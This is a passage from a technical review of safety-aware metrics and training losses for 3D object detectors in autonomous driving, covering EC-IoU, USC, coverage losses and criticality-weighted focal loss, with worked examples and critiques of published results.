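The weighted area is an integral with no convenient formula. Liao and colleagues approximate it by calculating the weight at each corner of the region and multiplying the geometric mean of those weights (for four corners, the fourth root of their product) by the ordinary area. They found that the result closely followed numerical integration even at α = 8. Above α = 16 the approximation can exceed 1, so they cap it when it does. Two overlapping rectangles share a region with at most eight corners, so EC-IoU takes barely longer to compute than IoU, which is useful when a training loss includes it for every box.

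### One metre too near, one metre too far

Suppose the ego vehicle is at 0 and an object 4 m long and 2 m wide is straight ahead, centred at 10 m. It extends from 8 to 12 m. One detector reports a box of the same size centred at 9 m, and another reports one centred at 11 m. Each box overlaps the object by 3 × 2 = 6 m², and the union of box and object is 10 m², so both boxes have an IoU of 0.60.

With α = 2, the weight of a corner is 100/ρ². The object's near corners are 8 m ahead and 1 m to the side, so ρ² is 65 and the weight is 1.54. For the far corners, ρ² is 145 and the weight is 0.69. The geometric mean of all four is 1.03, which gives a weighted area of 8.24 for the whole object. The near box covers the stretch from 8 to 11 m, where the mean weight is 1.12 and the weighted area 6.74. The far box covers 9 to 12 m, with a mean weight of 0.92 and a weighted area of 5.50. Both scores have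 the same denominator, 8.24 + 8 − 6 = 10.24:

- Near box: 6.74 / 10.24 ≈ 0.66
- Far box: 5.50 / 10.24 ≈ 0.54

Exact integration gives the same values to two decimal places.

For USC, suppose the boxes are also as tall as the object and the camera's height is between the object's bottom and top. The near box then passes both checks and scores 1. The far box's front is 9 m away instead of 8 m, so in the camera view it is 8/9 as wide and 8/9 as high as the object. Its IoGT is 64/81, or 0.79. The distance ratio is 0.89, and their product is 0.70.

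| Measure | Box centred at 9 m | Box centred at 11 m |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| USC | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SDE with sign | +1 m | −1 m |
| SDE as published | 1 m | 1 m |

USC separates the boxes most clearly here, but it can't rank boxes that are already safe. If the near box moves another metre towards the ego vehicle, to 8 m, it covers only half of the object. Its IoU drops to 0.33 and its EC-IoU to 0.40, but its USC stays at 1. A planner would have to stop 2 m early for such a box, and repeated errors of that size could make the vehicle very hesitant. Liao and colleagues (2026) give this saturation as their reason for also using EC-IoU.

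Both measures are less sensitive to unsafe placement when the object is farther away. If the object is centred at 40 m and the boxes are again 1 m off, EC-IoU is 0.61 for the near box and 0.58 for the far one, almost the same as IoU. The far box's USC rises from 0.70 to 0.93. This is defensible because the vehicle has time to correct the error as it approaches, but it means that neither score corresponds to a fixed error in metres. If a planner uses a 0.5 m buffer, it matters whether the box is more than 0.5 m too far away, and the signed SDE measures this directly.

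### How the measures change the picture

Deng and colleagues built SDE into average precision by counting a detection as correct only if its SDE is below 20 cm. They chose this limit because annotated boxes have a mean error of about 10 cm. A variant, SDE-APD, gives nearer objects more influence by dividing each object's weight by the cube of its distance. Dividing by the square would only give all distances equal influence, because the number of objects grows roughly with the square of the distance.

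Under ordinary average precision, PV-RCNN clearly beat PointPillars, a simpler and lighter lidar detector, by 0.797 to 0.720. Under SDE-APD, PointPillars was slightly ahead, by 0.817 to 0.808. PointPillars took the lead only when Deng and colleagues combined SDE with strong weighting towards nearby objects. PV-RCNN stayed ahead when they applied the same weighting to IoU-based precision, so distance weighting alone did not cause the change. A lead of 0.009 is little reason to choose PointPillars, but it shows that most of PointPillars' deficit under ordinary average precision came from distant objects and from errors that SDE does not count.

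EC-IoU similarly reversed the ranking of two camera detectors on KITTI. Liao and colleagues found that PGD beat SMOKE on cars under the standard rule, with an average precision of 12.8% against 12.0%. When a match required a high enough EC-IoU instead of IoU, SMOKE led by 16.8% to 14.5%. PGD was better at locating cars overall but less likely to place its boxes on their near side.

Their results on nuScenes point to a problem with one class of object. The table gives the mean IoU and EC-IoU of matched boxes.

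| Detector | Sensor | Car IoU | Car EC-IoU | Truck IoU | Truck EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSN | Lidar | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| FCOS3D | Camera | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| PGD | Camera | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

For cars the two scores are close, but for trucks EC-IoU is 0.08 to 0.18 lower than IoU with every detector. Liao and colleagues suggest that large vehicles are hard to cover properly from the ego vehicle's angle. The truck boxes probably left out the near end more often than the far end. If they were too near as often as too far, the effects would roughly cancel, as 0.66 and 0.54 average 0.60 in the worked example. IoU doesn't measure this bias, and judged by IoU alone, the two camera detectors would even seem to place truck boxes better than car boxes.

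USC ranks detectors differently from mAP and NDS mainly at close range. In the 2024 USC paper, Liao and colleagues scored the same four detectors on nuScenes objects within 10 m and required the box's centre to be within 1 m of the object's. PGD had a lower mAUSC than FCOS3D despite higher mAP and NDS, and the two lidar detectors showed a similar reversal.

For objects 10 to 20 m away, mAP and NDS tended to fall while mAUSC rose. Liao and colleagues attribute the rise to the tolerance built into USC. This is partly geometric, because an error of the same size in metres lowers USC less at a greater distance. The rise therefore doesn't mean the detectors placed distant boxes more accurately.

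Their 2026 benchmark covers more detectors on nuScenes, including PETR and BEVFusion. PGD and BEVFusion scored well on the standard metrics but less well on mAUSC, so a team choosing by mAP alone could overlook these detectors' errors in placing boxes. Camera detectors as a group scored closer to lidar detectors than they do under IoU or centre error. USC does not penalise a camera detector for boxes that are too large or too near, and it penalises boxes that are too far away only lightly, as the 0.93 in the example shows. This narrows the differences between detectors.

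A detector can have a lower mAUSC without placing boxes less safely, because each detector's average covers only the objects it found. Suppose one detector finds 60 easy objects and places them with a mean USC of 0.9. Another places the same 60 equally well and also finds 40 difficult ones, with a mean of 0.7. Its overall average is 0.82, lower than the first detector's despite finding more objects. To rule this out for BEVFusion, one would have to compare the detectors on objects that all of them found.

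### Whether the scores go with fewer collisions

Liao and colleagues checked their scores against collisions in Prescan, a driving simulator. In each run, an automated car drives from a hand-off zone to a parking space while a pedestrian crosses the driveway. An emergency function brakes fully whenever the detector reports an object within braking range. The car has no other way of avoiding the pedestrian, so the outcome depends mainly on the detector. The runs varied the type of pedestrian, the walking speed, the moment of crossing and conditions such as lighting.

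They tested twelve camera detectors (two baselines and ten fine-tuned versions) in 100 runs each. They then calculated the absolute Pearson correlation between each score and the collision rate, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

On its own, mAUSC does only slightly better than NDS. The gain comes from combining them, and Liao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In most runs the detector found the pedestrian, so where it placed the box mattered. In others it missed the pedestrian, which affects NDS but not mAUSC.

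Twelve detectors are too few to establish the order of these scores. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC, 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS and 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP. These intervals overlap widely and are probably too narrow, because the approximation assumes that the detectors are independent. All ten fine-tuned versions came from PGD, five with an ordinary loss and five with a loss meant to improve coverage. The correlations therefore mostly reflect differences between variants of one detector, and may not hold between a camera detector and a lidar detector. Each collision rate also has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, because it comes from only 100 runs.

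The braking rule also favours USC. A box that is too large or too near makes the car brake sooner, which can only help in this test, where nobody is following close behind. USC does not penalise those errors. If the planner had to keep traffic moving, or a motorcyclist were behind the car, boxes that are too near would cause problems that neither the simulation nor USC measures.

Another weakness is that mAUSC averages over all classes, while the hazard in every run was a pedestrian. On nuScenes, the five detectors trained for coverage had a mean mAUSC of 78.5%, against 75.7% for the five trained with the ordinary loss, but their pedestrian scores were nearly the same, at 0.732 and 0.729. Better coverage of pedestrians therefore probably does not explain much of the correlation, unless the difference was larger in the simulator than on nuScenes.

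A broader study, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), found that standard scores can correlate with driving outcomes much better than they did in Prescan. It tested 16 lidar detectors, made up of eight architectures each trained for 36 and for 72 hours, in a complete driving system in CARLA, another simulator. Each detector drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. Average precision had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions, and NDS had 0.907. Weighting average precision by the inverse of each object's distance raised its correlation to 0.955.

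Schreier and colleagues did not test USC or EC-IoU, so the studies' scores can't be compared directly. But distance-weighted precision, which needs no check of the near side, had a correlation at least as high as that of NDS-USC, and this sets a demanding standard for any new measure. One reason may be the mix of detectors, because different architectures and half-finished training probably produce larger differences in quality than fine-tuning does. If so, average precision would be enough to separate good detectors from poor ones, and USC would be useful mainly for choosing between similar ones.

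In the CARLA study, distance weighting lowered the correlation with the overall driving score, which includes how much of the route the vehicle completes, because the weighting favours cautious vehicles that cover less ground. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner and warn that another might react to different errors. Still, computing a score from recorded outputs takes about four minutes per detector, while the simulated drives take three days. NDS-USC is therefore a reasonable way to choose which detectors to simulate, though it cannot predict how many collisions a higher score would prevent.

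### What the scores leave out

USC and EC-IoU apply only to matched objects, so a missed pedestrian doesn't lower either score. NDS-USC includes misses through mAP, but mAP makes up only a quarter of it, while mAUSC makes up half. If the other components stay the same, a 2-point rise in mAUSC cancels a 4-point fall in mAP. A detector could therefore miss more objects and keep the same NDS-USC by placing the remaining boxes better. Engineers should report hazardous misses separately, using one of the criteria from the previous section.

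Neither measure takes speed into account. A box 1 m too far away gets the same score whether the ego vehicle is moving slowly through a car park or driving at 50 km/h, and whether the object is parked or approaching. Liao and colleagues leave time-to-collision and road geometry to future work. Both measures use the object's position relative to the ego vehicle but ignore where the vehicle is going, so a car parked alongside can affect the average as much as one straight ahead. SDE@t comes closest to accounting for speed and direction because it follows both road users along their paths, but it needs those paths and a reliable outline of the object.

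USC and EC-IoU also treat the annotated box as exact. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method for refitting annotated boxes along an object's whole track. One term in the calculation pushes each box away from the ego vehicle, because lidar points come mostly from an object's near faces and the method could otherwise fit the far face of the box to them. Annotation errors matter most on the near side, which USC and EC-IoU are meant to protect. If an annotated box is 30 cm too far away, a detector that reproduces it perfectly scores 1 on both measures but leaves 30 cm of the real object uncovered.

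## Training boxes to cover the near side of objects

The usual box loss penalises a box that is too near as much as one that is too far away. Engineers can change that by building a placement measure into the loss. Liao and colleagues have tried this with two measures, coverage and EC-IoU, retraining only camera-based detectors.

### From a score to a loss

A loss has to fall as the boxes improve, so the simplest way to turn a score into a loss is to subtract it from 1. The loss must also change gradually as the box changes, because training uses the gradient to adjust the network so that its boxes improve. The gradient is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each of the box's numbers. A yes-or-no test of full coverage would not show which small changes make the box better.

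Overlap scores have no gradient when the predicted and ground-truth boxes don't touch. *Research on target detection method of distracted driving behavior* (2024) points out that training then stalls, because IoU is 0 and stays at 0 if the predicted box moves slightly. This happens most easily with pedestrians, where a position error of 0.7 m can be enough to separate the boxes.

Some losses therefore add a term that works however far apart the boxes are. Distance-IoU (DIoU) adds the squared distance between the centres of the two boxes, divided by the squared diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both boxes. Efficient-IoU (EIoU) also penalises errors in width and length.

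### The coverage loss

The coverage loss uses a 3D version of IoGT, the share of the true box that lies inside the predicted one:

L_IoGT = 1 − volume(P ∩ G) / volume(G)

This loss fails on its own because oversized boxes satisfy it. A box 12 m long and 6 m wide can contain a 4 m by 2 m car completely. Its loss is then 0 and so is the gradient, so training never shrinks it, although its IoU is only 0.11. Liao and colleagues therefore mix coverage with an accuracy loss:

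L = λ·L_IoGT + (1 − λ)·L_accuracy

For accuracy they use smooth L1, which compares each of the box's numbers separately with its true value, much like PIXOR's box term. In their 2024 USC paper, λ weights the accuracy term instead, so λ = 0.8 there gives the same mixture as λ = 0.2 here.

In the earlier example of a 4 m car centred 10 m ahead and a box centred at 11 m, the box covers three-quarters of the car, so the coverage term, L_IoGT, is 0.25. Moving the box's near end towards the ego vehicle lowers this loss, while moving its far end has no effect. A box centred at 9 m also has a loss of 0.25, but there the loss falls when the far end moves outwards. The loss therefore penalises uncovered length equally at either end of the car. Liao and colleagues chose this deliberately to contain the whole object during training, even though USC only requires coverage as seen from the ego vehicle.

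When a network can't predict its own position errors, the coverage term makes it enlarge the box. Suppose the box for the 4 m car has the right length but is 0.4 m too near or too far, equally often. Lengthening it by e metres covers another e/2 metres of the car in both cases, which lowers L_IoGT by e/8. If the accuracy loss measures length in metres, the extra length costs e²/2. The total is lowest at

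e = λ / (8(1 − λ))

This gives about 3 cm for λ = 0.2, 12.5 cm for λ = 0.5 and 50 cm for λ = 0.8, and the effect grows quickly as λ approaches 1. These lengths are only illustrative because detectors scale their box numbers differently, so the effect of the same λ can be mild in one detector and strong in another.

### The EC-IoU loss

In the EC-IoU paper, Liao and colleagues define the second loss as

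L = 1 − EC-IoU + R

where R is either zero or the extra term from DIoU or EIoU. Because EC-IoU already penalises oversized boxes, this loss doesn't need a separate accuracy term.

The loss mainly shifts boxes instead of enlarging them. In the earlier example with α = 2, the loss is 0.34 for the box at 9 m and 0.46 for the box at 11 m. This difference matters only when the network can't determine the distance precisely. With a symmetric loss, it then learns to predict the middle of the plausible range, so the box is too far away about half the time. EC-IoU makes a nearer prediction optimal.

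For small errors along the line of sight, we can work out by how much. If the box moves slightly too far away, it uncovers a strip at the object's near end, with weight w_n, and sticks out by an equal strip at the far end. If it moves too near, it uncovers the far end, with weight w_f. Balancing the two costs gives the share of cases in which the best box is still too far away:

share too far = (1 + w_f) / (2 + w_n + w_f)

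For the car at 10 m, this share is 45% with α = 1, 40% with α = 2 and 30% with α = 4. If the distance errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the box moves about 13 cm nearer with α = 2 and 26 cm nearer with α = 4. For a car at 30 m with α = 2, the share is 47%, which is hardly different from ordinary training. By the braking formula given earlier, a vehicle travelling at 54 km/h needs critical braking for a stationary object at that distance. EC-IoU therefore helps mostly at close range and low speed.

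A quantile loss would let an engineer directly choose the share of boxes that should cover the near side. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses one for 2D boxes in images. The method adds outputs to a trained detector, freezes the original weights and trains each new output to estimate a chosen percentile of a box coordinate. Training an output to estimate the 10th percentile of the distance to an object's near side would aim to place the box too far away in only one case in ten, whatever the distance. The estimated percentiles would still need a correction on separate data before an engineer could rely on the coverage.

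Liao and colleagues first tested the EC-IoU loss on isolated boxes, without a detector. They took more than 9,000 pairs of starting and target boxes and adjusted each starting box by gradient descent for 180 steps. With the DIoU term added, the EC-IoU loss produced higher EC-IoU scores than the ordinary losses throughout. Without any extra term, it did only marginally better than plain IoU. The EC-IoU and ordinary losses performed comparably on ordinary IoU, so favoring the near side did little to reduce accuracy.

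### Testing the coverage loss on FCOS3D and PGD

The first trials of the coverage loss were small. Liao and colleagues trained FCOS3D from scratch on nuScenes-mini, a ten-scene sample of nuScenes, with λ = 0.2, and also fine-tuned on simulated parking scenes. These trials can show whether the idea is workable, but ten scenes contain too little traffic to measure a difference of a few points reliably, and a simulated car park includes few road situations.

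Their 2024 experiment with PGD is more informative. They fine-tuned a published version of PGD on part of nuScenes ten times, five times with the mixed loss and five times with smooth L1 alone. Each run lasted six epochs, or passes through the data. The resulting ten detectors are the ones used in the Prescan test. The table gives the averages, with USC scores for the three classes they list.

| Fine-tuning | NDS | mAUSC | Pedestrian | Car | Truck |
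|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.76% | 75.35% | 0.728 | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| Smooth L1 | 50.68% | 75.69% | 0.729 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
| Coverage and smooth L1 | 50.88% | 78.54% | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.805 |

mAUSC rose by about 3 points without a drop in NDS, which is encouraging because a coverage loss could have reduced accuracy. Trucks show a slight trade-off. Their coverage was better than with smooth L1, but their mean centre error grew from 49.7 to 50.3 cm.

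The class scores make the 3.2-point rise in the average harder to interpret. Pedestrians, cars and trucks each gained only 0.2 to 0.4 points over the detector before fine-tuning, so most of the rise must have come from classes missing from the table. The other nuScenes classes include buses, bicycles and motorcycles, but also traffic cones and barriers. Better coverage is more likely to prevent an injury when the object is a motorcycle than when it is a traffic cone.

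### Fine-tuning PGD on KITTI

Liao and colleagues first used the EC-IoU loss on a real detector in 2024, when they fine-tuned PGD on KITTI for six epochs. PGD's output is partly in image coordinates, so they converted it into ordinary 3D boxes before calculating the overlap. They set α to 1 and left out the DIoU and EIoU terms, reasoning that an already trained detector does not need the extra guidance. For comparison, they also fine-tuned PGD with a plain IoU loss.

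The table gives average precision in per cent, with matching by IoU (standard) or by EC-IoU (ego-centric).

| Training | Pedestrian, standard | Pedestrian, ego-centric | Car, standard | Car, ego-centric | mAP, standard | mAP, ego-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.20 | 5.59 | 12.82 | 14.48 | 5.93 | 7.23 |
| With IoU loss | 3.72 | 4.45 | 13.58 | 17.95 | 7.21 | 9.36 |
| With EC-IoU loss | 4.50 | 5.26 | 14.63 | 18.45 | 7.42 | 10.07 |

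Fine-tuning with plain IoU raises ego-centric mAP from 7.23 to 9.36, and the ego-centric weighting adds another 0.71 points, bringing it to 10.07. Liao and colleagues highlight the total improvement of 39%, but three-quarters of it comes from further training with an overlap loss that gives the near side no extra weight.

Even those 0.71 points are uncertain, because the table reports the best of ten runs. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a loss whose results vary more between runs can score higher without being better on average. The mean and spread of the ten runs would have been much more useful.

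The KITTI averages also depend heavily on cyclists, whose results Liao and colleagues leave out of the table because there are too few samples. If mAP is the simple mean of the three classes, ego-centric precision for cyclists must have risen from about 1.6 to 6.5, which accounts for more than half of the gain in ego-centric mAP. The result for cars is a better guide. It rose from 14.48 before fine-tuning to 17.95 with IoU and 18.45 with EC-IoU.

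Ego-centric precision for pedestrians fell from 5.59 to 5.26, although the loss was supposed to improve it. Liao and colleagues suspect this happened because pedestrians are small and the dataset has few of them (4,487, compared with 28,742 cars). They add that close pedestrians are rarer in such data than close cars, and EC-IoU behaves almost like IoU for distant objects.

The missing gradient may be another reason. A camera detector can easily misjudge a pedestrian's distance by more than the pedestrian's own depth, and an overlap loss then provides no gradient to correct the box. This would fit the even larger fall to 4.45 with plain IoU. The DIoU term would provide a gradient, so leaving it out may have been a mistake for this class. Rerunning the experiment with the term included would be an easy way to check.

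### Fine-tuning PGD and PETR on nuScenes

The 2026 experiment by Liao and colleagues is better designed in one important respect, because it reports averages of three runs. They trained PGD and PETR for 12 epochs, then for six more with either the original loss or the EC-IoU loss, so the comparison accounts for the benefit of extra training. All values below were measured after fine-tuning, and the EC-IoU column gives the mean for matched boxes.

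| Detector | Fine-tuning loss | EC-IoU | Mean centre error | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Original | 0.397 | 0.626 m | 64.19% |
| PGD | EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.408 | 0.592 m | 65.28% |
| PGD | EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.405 | 0.619 m | 65.36% |
| PETR | Original | 0.360 | 0.660 m | 64.10% |
| PETR | EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.363 | 0.653 m | 64.68% |
| PETR | EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.365 | 0.651 m | 64.79% |

NDS-USC rises by a modest 1.2 points for PGD and 0.7 points for PETR, but every setting improved on the original loss in all three columns for both detectors, which have quite different architectures. In one example scene, PETR's boxes moved towards the ego vehicle and covered more of the near side, as intended. Liao and colleagues do not report how much the three runs differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is due to chance.

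This experiment did not include a plain IoU loss for comparison. On KITTI, most of the improvement came from using an overlap loss of any kind, and the same could be true here. PGD's mean centre error also fell, which makes this more plausible, because a loss that only pulled boxes closer to the ego vehicle would probably not make their centres more accurate. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the ego-centric weighting with repeated runs. That would require fine-tuning the same detector several times with each loss (the original, plain IoU and EC-IoU) and reporting the spread of results.

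Adding the EC-IoU loss does not always improve accuracy either. In SparseDrive, which both detects objects and plans the vehicle's path, it raised the EC-IoU score but lowered NDS by up to one point.

Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated these experiments. Kaul and colleagues mention that EC-IoU improves mAP as a training loss, but only when describing earlier work. There are also no results for lidar detectors. Lidar measures distance much more accurately, which leaves less uncertainty for the loss to act on, so the benefit may well be smaller.

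### Other ways to train the near side

The best independent support for the general idea comes from lidar detectors trained to locate an object's nearest corner. *CornerPoint3D* points out that to place an object's centre, a lidar detector must estimate how far the object extends behind its visible surfaces. It bases this estimate on typical sizes learned from its training data, so the estimate is wrong when cars in another dataset have a different average size.

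EdgeHead, an add-on described in the same paper, refines boxes from an existing detector. Its loss compares the nearest corner of the predicted box with that of the true box. EdgeHead also corrects the heading but does not change the size. Before measuring the corner error, it rotates the initial box to the true heading, because a later heading correction would otherwise move the corner out of place again.

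Zhang and colleagues trained SECOND, a lidar detector, on the Waymo dataset and tested it on KITTI, scoring how accurately it placed the two surfaces nearest the sensor. Average precision was 10.9% for SECOND alone and 14.7% with EdgeHead. As a control, they tested an otherwise identical add-on that corrected the centre, which reached 12.1%. The EC-IoU work on nuScenes lacks this kind of control. About two-thirds of the gain on this measure therefore came from correcting the corner rather than the centre, and the rest from adding a second stage.

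The full CornerPoint3D detector, which replaces CenterPoint's map of likely centres with a map of likely nearest corners, worked less well than adding EdgeHead to CenterPoint. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on nuScenes, CenterPoint's precision was 23.2% for near surfaces and 30.7% for whole 3D boxes. CornerPoint3D lowered these to 21.1% and 26.8%, while adding EdgeHead to CenterPoint raised them to 26.9% and 32.5%. Refining the near side is therefore the safer choice for a detector that will work in the conditions it was trained for.

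Meng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Encoding and Annotating of 3D Bounding Box*, also predict corners instead of centres and report a gain of 3.5% in average precision on KITTI. But both methods are designed for accuracy and penalise a corner that is too near as much as one that is too far, so they should reduce under-coverage only by reducing error in general.

Camera detectors can have the opposite bias. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) shows that a common way of calculating distance from an object's height in the image gives the distance to its visible front surface, not its centre. A detector that treated this as the distance to the centre would place the box about half an object's length too near. Fixing the formula would improve accuracy but could remove an accidental safety margin, so engineers should then recheck that boxes cover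 the near side of objects.

*Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure based on the corners nearest the ego vehicle. The paper uses it to match boxes with objects during evaluation but does not turn it into a loss. The measure treats boxes that are too near the same as boxes that are too far away, so a team using it for hardening would have to add the asymmetry.

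### What happens to missed objects

Both losses act on the position, size and heading of boxes that training has paired with an object. They do not change the classification term, so the detector still misses a pedestrian whose predicted probability is below the confidence threshold, even if the box is better placed.

mAP can rise after fine-tuning even if the detector finds no new objects. At the strictest nuScenes matching distance, 0.5 m, reducing a box's position error from 0.55 m to 0.45 m turns a miss into a match. The rise in PGD's nuScenes mAP from 46.9% to 47.6% with α = 4 therefore doesn't show that it found more objects.

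Fine-tuning can also change how many objects the detector misses, because the box and classification outputs usually share most of the network, and a change that helps one may hurt the other. A team should therefore count hazardous misses before and after fine-tuning at the same confidence threshold, using a matching distance large enough that small shifts in position don't affect the count.

### Using these losses in practice

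Fine-tuning a trained detector is the sensible default because its boxes mostly overlap their objects already, which gives an overlap loss a usable gradient. Training from scratch with such a loss is harder. *Deep Dive Into Gradients* attributes the plain 3D IoU loss's slow convergence to heading errors distorting its gradient, and *Marginalized Generalized IoU (MGIoU)* (2025) notes that related losses have difficulty with rotated boxes.

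If a new architecture or sensor requires training from scratch, the accuracy loss should dominate at first. Liao and colleagues suggest shifting the balance towards coverage in the later stages. For EC-IoU, the results on simulated boxes support including the DIoU term, which pulls in boxes that don't yet overlap anything. Detectors normally train on a mixture of losses. For example, *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives its parameter-by-parameter loss a weight of 2 and an overlap loss a weight of 1. EC-IoU could replace the overlap loss in such a detector.

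Before retraining, it is worth checking whether the boxes are too far away. Liao and colleagues found a clear case in CoopDet3D, a detector that can combine the vehicle's sensors with roadside ones. When they matched boxes by EC-IoU instead of IoU, mAP fell from 67.5% to 55.8% for the version combining vehicle and roadside lidar, but only from 57.0% to 55.1% for the version using the vehicle's lidar alone. The roadside data helped find objects but seems to have pulled boxes away from the ego vehicle. Liao and colleagues propose EC-IoU fine-tuning as a remedy but have not yet tried it.

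For the coverage loss, λ = 0.2 is a reasonable starting point because experimental results support it, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer it. A detector with a differently scaled accuracy loss may need another value. For EC-IoU, α = 2 seems the better first choice. With PGD, α = 4 gained only 0.08 points more in NDS-USC and lost most of the improvement in centre error. PETR did slightly better with α = 4, but the differences are too small to establish which value is better.

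Computing the loss adds little time. Most of the time goes to repeated training runs, which a team needs to tell a real gain from chance. On nuScenes, one fine-tuning run on four L40S graphics cards took about 18 hours for PGD and 16 hours for PETR. Comparing three losses with three runs each would take about 650 GPU-hours for PGD. The smaller coverage experiment took about two hours per run on a single card.

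The main side effect to watch for is over-conservative boxes. With the coverage loss, these should be longer or wider than the true boxes on average, which engineers can check by comparing sizes class by class. With EC-IoU, the signed Support Distance Error is a better check, because the boxes may keep their size but move too close to the ego vehicle. In either case, a rising USC with a falling IoU is a warning sign.

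Width needs particular attention because a parked car's box that is 30 cm too wide on the traffic side can extend into the ego vehicle's path and make it brake unnecessarily. Oversized boxes can also create new misses in a crowd. When the boxes of two neighbouring pedestrians grow until they overlap heavily, non-maximum suppression may treat them as duplicates and delete one.

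## Weighting training toward objects that must not be missed

To reduce dangerous misses, a team has to change the classification loss, which shapes the probability that the network gives each box. The box-placement losses leave the classification loss unchanged.

### How a detector learns to report an object

The standard classification loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The correct class is "car" in a cell that contains a car and "background" everywhere else. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

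However, almost every location is background. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) gives an imbalance of 1,000 to 1 as an example. Suppose PIXOR correctly assigns a 99% probability of background to each of 35,000 cells. Those cells still contribute a total loss of about 350, while a missed car covering 45 cells, each given a 0.1 probability of being a car, contributes only 104. Much of the training effort then goes into background that the network already classifies correctly.

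Focal loss corrects this by shrinking the loss wherever the network is already right:

L = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, which worked best for Lin and colleagues, the background's total loss falls from 350 to 0.04, while the missed car's falls only from 104 to 84. They also multiply the loss by a constant, α, that balances objects against background. *Focal Loss in 3D Object Detection* (2018) applied the idea to lidar. With γ = 2, the 3D-FCN detector's average precision rose from 33.1% to 35.9% on objects of moderate difficulty.

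Focal loss gives more weight to objects that are hard to detect, which aren't necessarily dangerous. If the detector assigns a probability of 0.1 to a half-hidden pedestrian 60 m away, focal loss keeps 81% of the cross-entropy loss for that pedestrian. If it assigns 0.6 to a pedestrian 8 m ahead, focal loss keeps only 16%, even if the detection threshold is 0.7 and the detector is still missing that person.

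### What a criticality weight changes

The obvious remedy is to multiply each object's loss by its criticality. Suppose a pedestrian close ahead has a criticality of 0.9 and one farther away has 0.3. Detecting either pedestrian depends on the same network weights, so a change that helps detect one can make the other harder to detect. For simplicity, assume the two detection probabilities always add up to 1.

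Without criticality weights, the total cross-entropy is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5. With them, the loss is

0.9 · (−ln p_near) + 0.3 · (−ln p_far)

and it is lowest at p_near = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the distant pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector used to miss both and now finds the near one. With a threshold of 0.4, it used to find both and now misses the distant one.

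The weights matter here only because the network cannot raise both probabilities to nearly 1. If it could, it would do so with any positive weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found in experiments that weights changed the results early in training, but after enough epochs most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 made no visible difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect mathematically for networks that can separate their training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and got consistent results.

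These studies concern classification, and a detector may never separate its training data so cleanly. Still, they give reason to apply criticality weights in a short fine-tuning run and to check the benefit on new data. Some regularisation, which penalises large network weights, also preserved part of the effect of weighting in these studies.

### A focal loss that depends on criticality

Lyssenko and colleagues built criticality into focal loss for pedestrians. Their score κ, introduced earlier, combines a collision score with a distance score. Each falls from 1 to 0 along a parabola, so a pedestrian halfway to both the time limit and the distance limit gets 0.75. They calculate the scores from a map and annotated positions and speeds. The detector needs these only during training.

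Instead of multiplying the loss by κ, they subtract κ from the focal exponent:

L = −α(1 − p)^(γ − κ) · ln p, with γ = 2

A non-critical pedestrian (κ = 0) gets the ordinary focal loss. For a fully critical one (κ = 1), the exponent drops to 1, which multiplies the loss by 1 / (1 − p). This factor grows as the detector gets better at recognizing the pedestrian. The last column below gives the corresponding change in the gradient, which is how strongly training pushes the network's raw score upwards.

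| Current probability | Loss, κ = 1 relative to κ = 0 | Gradient, κ = 1 relative to κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 6.7 times |

Below a probability of about 0.24, the adapted loss has a slightly smaller gradient than ordinary focal loss, so it gives little extra help with a critical pedestrian whom the network overlooks completely. It mainly raises borderline scores and keeps high ones high. A plain multiplier would increase the gradient by the same factor at every probability.

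Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss on two image detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, the detector that Lin and colleagues designed to demonstrate focal loss. They first trained both on nuImages, a related set of annotated images, and then for about four epochs on nuScenes images from the front camera. They divided the validation pedestrians into three groups:

- Critical pedestrians are within 20 m and have a reachability-based time-to-collision below 1.7 s. There are 159 of them, about 2% of the total.
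- Potentially critical pedestrians are within 20 m but have a longer time-to-collision. There are 1,126.
- All others count as non-critical.

The table converts recall in the first two groups into numbers of misses.

| Detector | Loss | Critical misses | Potentially critical misses | Non-critical recall | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 2 | 19 | 236 | 44.1% | 78.2% |
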